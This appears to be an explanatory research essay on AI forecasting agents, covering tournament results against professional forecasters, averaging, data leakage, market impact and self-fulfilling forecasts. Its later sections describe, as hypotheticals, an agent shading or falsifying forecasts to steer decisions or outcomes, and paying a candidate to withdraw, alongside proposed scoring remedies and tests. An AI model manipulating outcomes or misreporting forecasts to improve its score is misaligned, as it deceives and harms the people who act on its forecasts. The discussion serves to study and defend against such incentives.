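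The model also needs instructions for turning its notes into a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, gives the same instructions to all its own test bots. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario that leads to a "no" and one that leads to a "yes". The instructions also state that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time.

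Many of the strongest systems produce several forecasts and combine them. The benefit follows from the Brier score:

score of the average forecast = average score of the forecasts − average squared gap between each forecast and their average

Averaging therefore helps more when the forecasts disagree more. Liptay's team ran four agents on 1,367 questions, and the agents' scores averaged about 0.138. The average of their forecasts scored 0.125, so a typical forecast was 11 or 12 percentage points from the average of the four. The team's best system, which did more than average the forecasts, scored 0.119. Cassi AI, another forecasting company, has an additional language model read the reasoning behind several forecasts before it produces a final one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

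### Results against human experts

Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, and it picks the bots by their results on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did.

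| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. Individually, the professionals were still ahead, taking the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

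The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on its ForecastBench benchmark. But it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering later questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's teams discuss and revise theirs. The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity because the professionals and the bots answered the same questions in the same season.

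The agents are strong partly because they can read so much. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, writes that Preseen's agent interpreted Amharic election results from official Ethiopian documents to answer a single question. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the agents are being compared with people who have AI help.

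Agents are weaker at judging whether people will do what they say. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of the worst forecasts by their strongest single agent, and they found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In one of these, the leader of a Nigerian university union had threatened a total strike. The agent took him at his word and gave a 72% chance of a strike lasting at least a week. It had read his remark that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. The union suspended its action and later signed an agreement with the government.

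The results don't yet show how far agents will improve. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is chance. Scott Alexander, who quotes them on Astral Codex Ten, points to a trend of about 0.9 points a month, which would put bots well ahead of the best humans within a year if it continued. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to favour either view.

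### Questions the forecasts could not affect

A bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries in a Metaculus tournament gave the company no reason to change how many cars it delivered. The tournaments therefore resemble a silent test.

Developers also test agents on questions whose answers are already known, so they can score the forecasts immediately instead of waiting months, but it is difficult to keep the answers from the agent. Liptay and colleagues used 1,417 questions from October 2025 and let agents search only a frozen library of about 15 million web documents from when the questions were written, so that searches could not reveal the outcomes. They still had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of knowing the answers.

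Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic statistics for a past date such as May 2005, told them to use nothing else they knew from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same statistics but changed the current date to one far in the future. A model that followed the instruction would have given the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models tested did.

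Even without leaks, a test on past questions can't measure the response function because, as in a silent test, nobody could react to the forecasts. Tests of trading have the same limitation. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) evaluates trading agents by replaying records from the prediction market Kalshi. The replay can include the orders that were waiting at the time, but it can't show how other traders would have changed their prices after noticing the agent.

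Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and an agent correctly puts the chance of a payout at 60%. If the price never moved, $10,000 would buy 20,000 contracts with an expected profit of $2,000. If every $1,000 the agent spends raises the price by a cent, the same $10,000 buys about 18,200 contracts and the expected profit drops to about $940. The price also ends at 60 cents, so the next trader with the same forecast has no expected profit from buying.

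The agents' advantage over the market may be greatest where prices move most easily. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with Kalshi prices on 150 markets, without showing the models the prices. Just after a market opened, four of the models that could search the web had a lower Brier score than the market, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, had 17% less error. Just before it closed, all ten had at least 73% more error than the market. Early prices may reflect only a few trades, so an agent has more information to add, but a modest order will probably also move the price further.

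### Trading on the forecasts

The founder of Preseen told Alexander that his agent had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling the money about every two weeks. Alexander asked whether he could multiply it as much again in the next seven months. The founder said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited, his agent had already taken it, and people with similar agents were starting to compete with him.

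That is one founder's account, and founders whose agents lost money are less likely to tell bloggers. It is plausible, though, because published stock predictors also lose much of their profit once other investors trade on them. The agent's forecasts of events may have stayed just as accurate. But its implied forecast that the market price was wrong stopped being true, because its own purchases helped correct the price.

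*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates a market for one asset, in which the price moves with the balance of buy and sell orders. As language models replaced traders who ignored the asset's value, the price tracked that value more and more closely. The paper attributes the gain partly to agents agreeing with one another on the basis of accurate information. The same agreement would presumably push the price the wrong way if they all relied on the same mistaken report.

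Other researchers have built markets in which trades move the price. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), teams of agents take turns trading in experimental prediction markets, so each trade changes the price that the next agent sees. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* simulates traders with large budgets, though not AI agents specifically, and examines how long they can distort a price when others follow the herd. No study seems to have identified agents' trades on a real exchange and measured how far they moved prices.

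Market prices also influence agents. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's written reasoning for one meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If traders rely on such a system, they can mistake a forecast that repeats an error in the market price for independent confirmation of that price.

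### Errors in common

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy because individual errors partly cancel, but errors that everybody shares don't cancel. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, although three different companies had built them. When N forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent forecasts would:

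N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.3.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models were scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who each gave the true chance of every event would therefore have identical errors and a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. The models were also old by 2026 and answered without searching the web. Liptay's results show that agents that do their own research still disagree enough for averaging to help. But all three models shared a bias toward overestimating how often the answer would be "yes".

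### Forecasts that people follow

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after the end of January. The crowd had moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but the models and the crowd could both have been moving towards the truth. After he adjusted for the eventual outcome, the crowd moved only 0.23 points for every 10 points that separated it from the models, which could easily be chance.

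The study is weak evidence that people ignore AI forecasts. Spiro calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It covers about the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have relied on ChatGPT for forecasting, and it uses forecasts from models released later. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. The crowd's Brier score was 0.084, about half that of the best model (lower is better), so its members had little reason to follow the models. A manager who has no forecasting experience but has an agent that matches professional forecasters would have more reason to follow it.

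Alexander asked two agents for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch's agent gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's allies had just put much of their money and effort into winning such a treaty, and he chose not to give up because he thought agents were probably bad at such unusual questions. If he and the other supporters had stopped, the treaty would have become less likely and the low forecasts would have looked even more accurate. Nobody could then have told whether the campaign had been hopeless anyway or the forecasts had helped to end it.

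### Whether accuracy rewards steering

So far, any influence has been a side effect, but an agent could also learn to choose forecasts because of their influence. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), listed on the page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes a machine that can predict almost anything. People in the story begin to wonder whether a machine built only to be accurate would choose predictions that make themselves true. It could do this without seeking power or money, because a forecast scores well when the world matches it, and publishing the forecast is one way to change the world.

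Most training does not reward a model for influencing the events it predicts. Developers train language models to predict text that already exists, and they can train forecasters on questions that have already resolved. These data stay the same whatever the model predicts, so a forecast that would have influenced events scores no better than one that wouldn't. If developers instead train an agent on the outcomes of forecasts that people have read, the training method determines whether the agent is rewarded for its influence.

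For the candidate whose chance of winning is 30% plus half the announced probability, two ways of adjusting the forecast lead to different results. One method moves the forecast slightly towards each outcome. On average, this raises forecasts below 60% and lowers those above it, so the forecast settles at 60%, which is correct. Another method tries slightly different forecasts and keeps those with better Brier scores. Its forecast rises to 100%, which is inaccurate but scores best in this example. The results differ because the first method treats each outcome as given, while the second also rewards a forecast for its influence on the outcome.

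A training method that doesn't reward influence can still do harm. In the earlier example of a newspaper forecasting bank runs, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-fulfilling. If the newspaper applies the first method to many similar banks and starts at 50%, its forecasts drift down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, they drift up to 90% and most of the banks suffer runs.

A model trained on fixed data might also come to pursue accuracy as a goal, and could then steer events to match its forecasts once people respond to them. Training on fixed data would not remove such a model, because it would behave exactly like a harmless one until its forecasts had some influence. This argument is theoretical, and no public experiment seems to have found such a goal in a forecasting agent.

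### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove the incentive. A random draw decides, before anyone sees an answer, whether to seal it. If the answer is sealed, nobody reads it and the system later receives a score for its accuracy. If people read the answer, the system gets the same fixed reward whatever happens. With a 1% chance of sealing,

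expected reward = 0.01 × expected score when nobody reads the forecast + 0.99 × fixed reward

Only the first part depends on the forecast, and there the forecast can't change the outcome. The system therefore does best by reporting the true chance of the event if nobody reads its answer. In effect, the scheme trains the system on randomly chosen tests in which nobody sees the forecast.

The resulting forecast is correct only if it stays private, like the traffic analyst's forecast of 80 drivers. It is still useful to a health agency that wants to know how an epidemic would spread if the agency issued no warning, but not to someone who needs to know what will happen after the forecast is published.

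The scheme also requires many questions. At a 1% chance of sealing, a developer needs about 100,000 to get 1,000 scores. Somebody also has to leave an alarming forecast sealed even when reading it could save lives. Sealing one answer doesn't isolate the event if a similar agent has published its own. If most agents give nearly the same forecast, the public will react to it anyway, and the system will learn from outcomes that include that reaction, even on its sealed answers.

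### Joint scoring rules

People often use forecasts to choose between options, which gives a forecaster another way to improve its score. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success under plan A and 20% under plan B. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the manager picks plan A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it claims that plan A has only a 10% chance, the manager picks plan B, and the honest 20% forecast for that plan has an expected score of 0.16. Nobody discovers the lie, because plan A is never tried.

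Rubi Hudson's solution is to give each of two forecasters its own Brier score minus its rival's. The manager averages their forecasts and picks the plan with the higher average. Plan B is easier to predict, but choosing it improves both forecasters' scores equally, so neither gains by steering the manager towards it. If one forecaster claims 10% for plan A while the other honestly says 50%, the averages are 30% for plan A and 20% for plan B. The manager still picks plan A, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is 0.16 worse than its rival's. Hudson proved that when both forecasters know the true chances, in every equilibrium the manager picks the better plan and both forecasters predict it honestly. In a toy environment, he found that training on these scores also made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that forecasters had already learned.

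The proof depends on the forecasters having the same beliefs. Suppose the rival knows nothing and always says 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. The informed forecaster can again claim 10% for plan A and 20% for plan B. The averages are now 30% and 35%, so the manager picks plan B and the informed forecaster finishes 0.09 ahead, when they would have tied by being honest.

Hudson suggests using two copies of one model, which would have matching beliefs. That works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed. If each expects the other to answer as it does, every answer ends in a tie, so neither gains by answering honestly.

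*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers another remedy: score a forecast only by how far it is from the chance that it produced, and leave out how predictable the event was. This is easy when one forecast applies to two independent cases, such as two similar students with the same announced risk of dropping out. If the forecast is f and the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the score could be

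(f − y₁) × (f − y₂)

The average of this is (f − p)², where p is a student's chance of dropping out once the forecast is made. It is zero for any correct forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by pushing students towards a more predictable outcome. Two self-fulfilling forecasts therefore get the same score, even if one leads to a better outcome. The method also can't be used for a single election, which has only one outcome.

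### Agents that also act

These remedies assume that a system can influence events only through its forecasts, but some agents can also send messages, spend money or trade. Under joint scoring, such an agent gains nothing by making the world more predictable for everyone, but it still gains by making its own forecast right and its rival's wrong. If both agents expect the same candidate to win an election, one could forecast that the opponent will win and pay the favorite to withdraw. Sealing the forecasts would not prevent this, because an agent can still work to make a sealed forecast come true.

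A trader's profits create the same incentive, since a contract pays out when the event happens, whoever caused it. Some bettors have already acted on it. Alexander mentions some who threatened journalists to make them cover up information that would have lost the bettors money. Training an agent on its profits is also like the second training method, because each reward includes the effects of the agent's own actions. In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, trading programs that learned this way came to hold back from competing, but they were simple programs in an artificial market, and language models trained mainly on text might behave differently.

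Developers could test their agents for steering by asking them to forecast events whose response functions the developers had set, and explaining how each forecast would affect the result. In the election example, an honest agent would forecast 60%, and one that optimized only its Brier score would forecast 100%. There seems to be no published test of this kind on the agents that now match professional forecasters, although it would cost little more to run than the tournaments they already enter.
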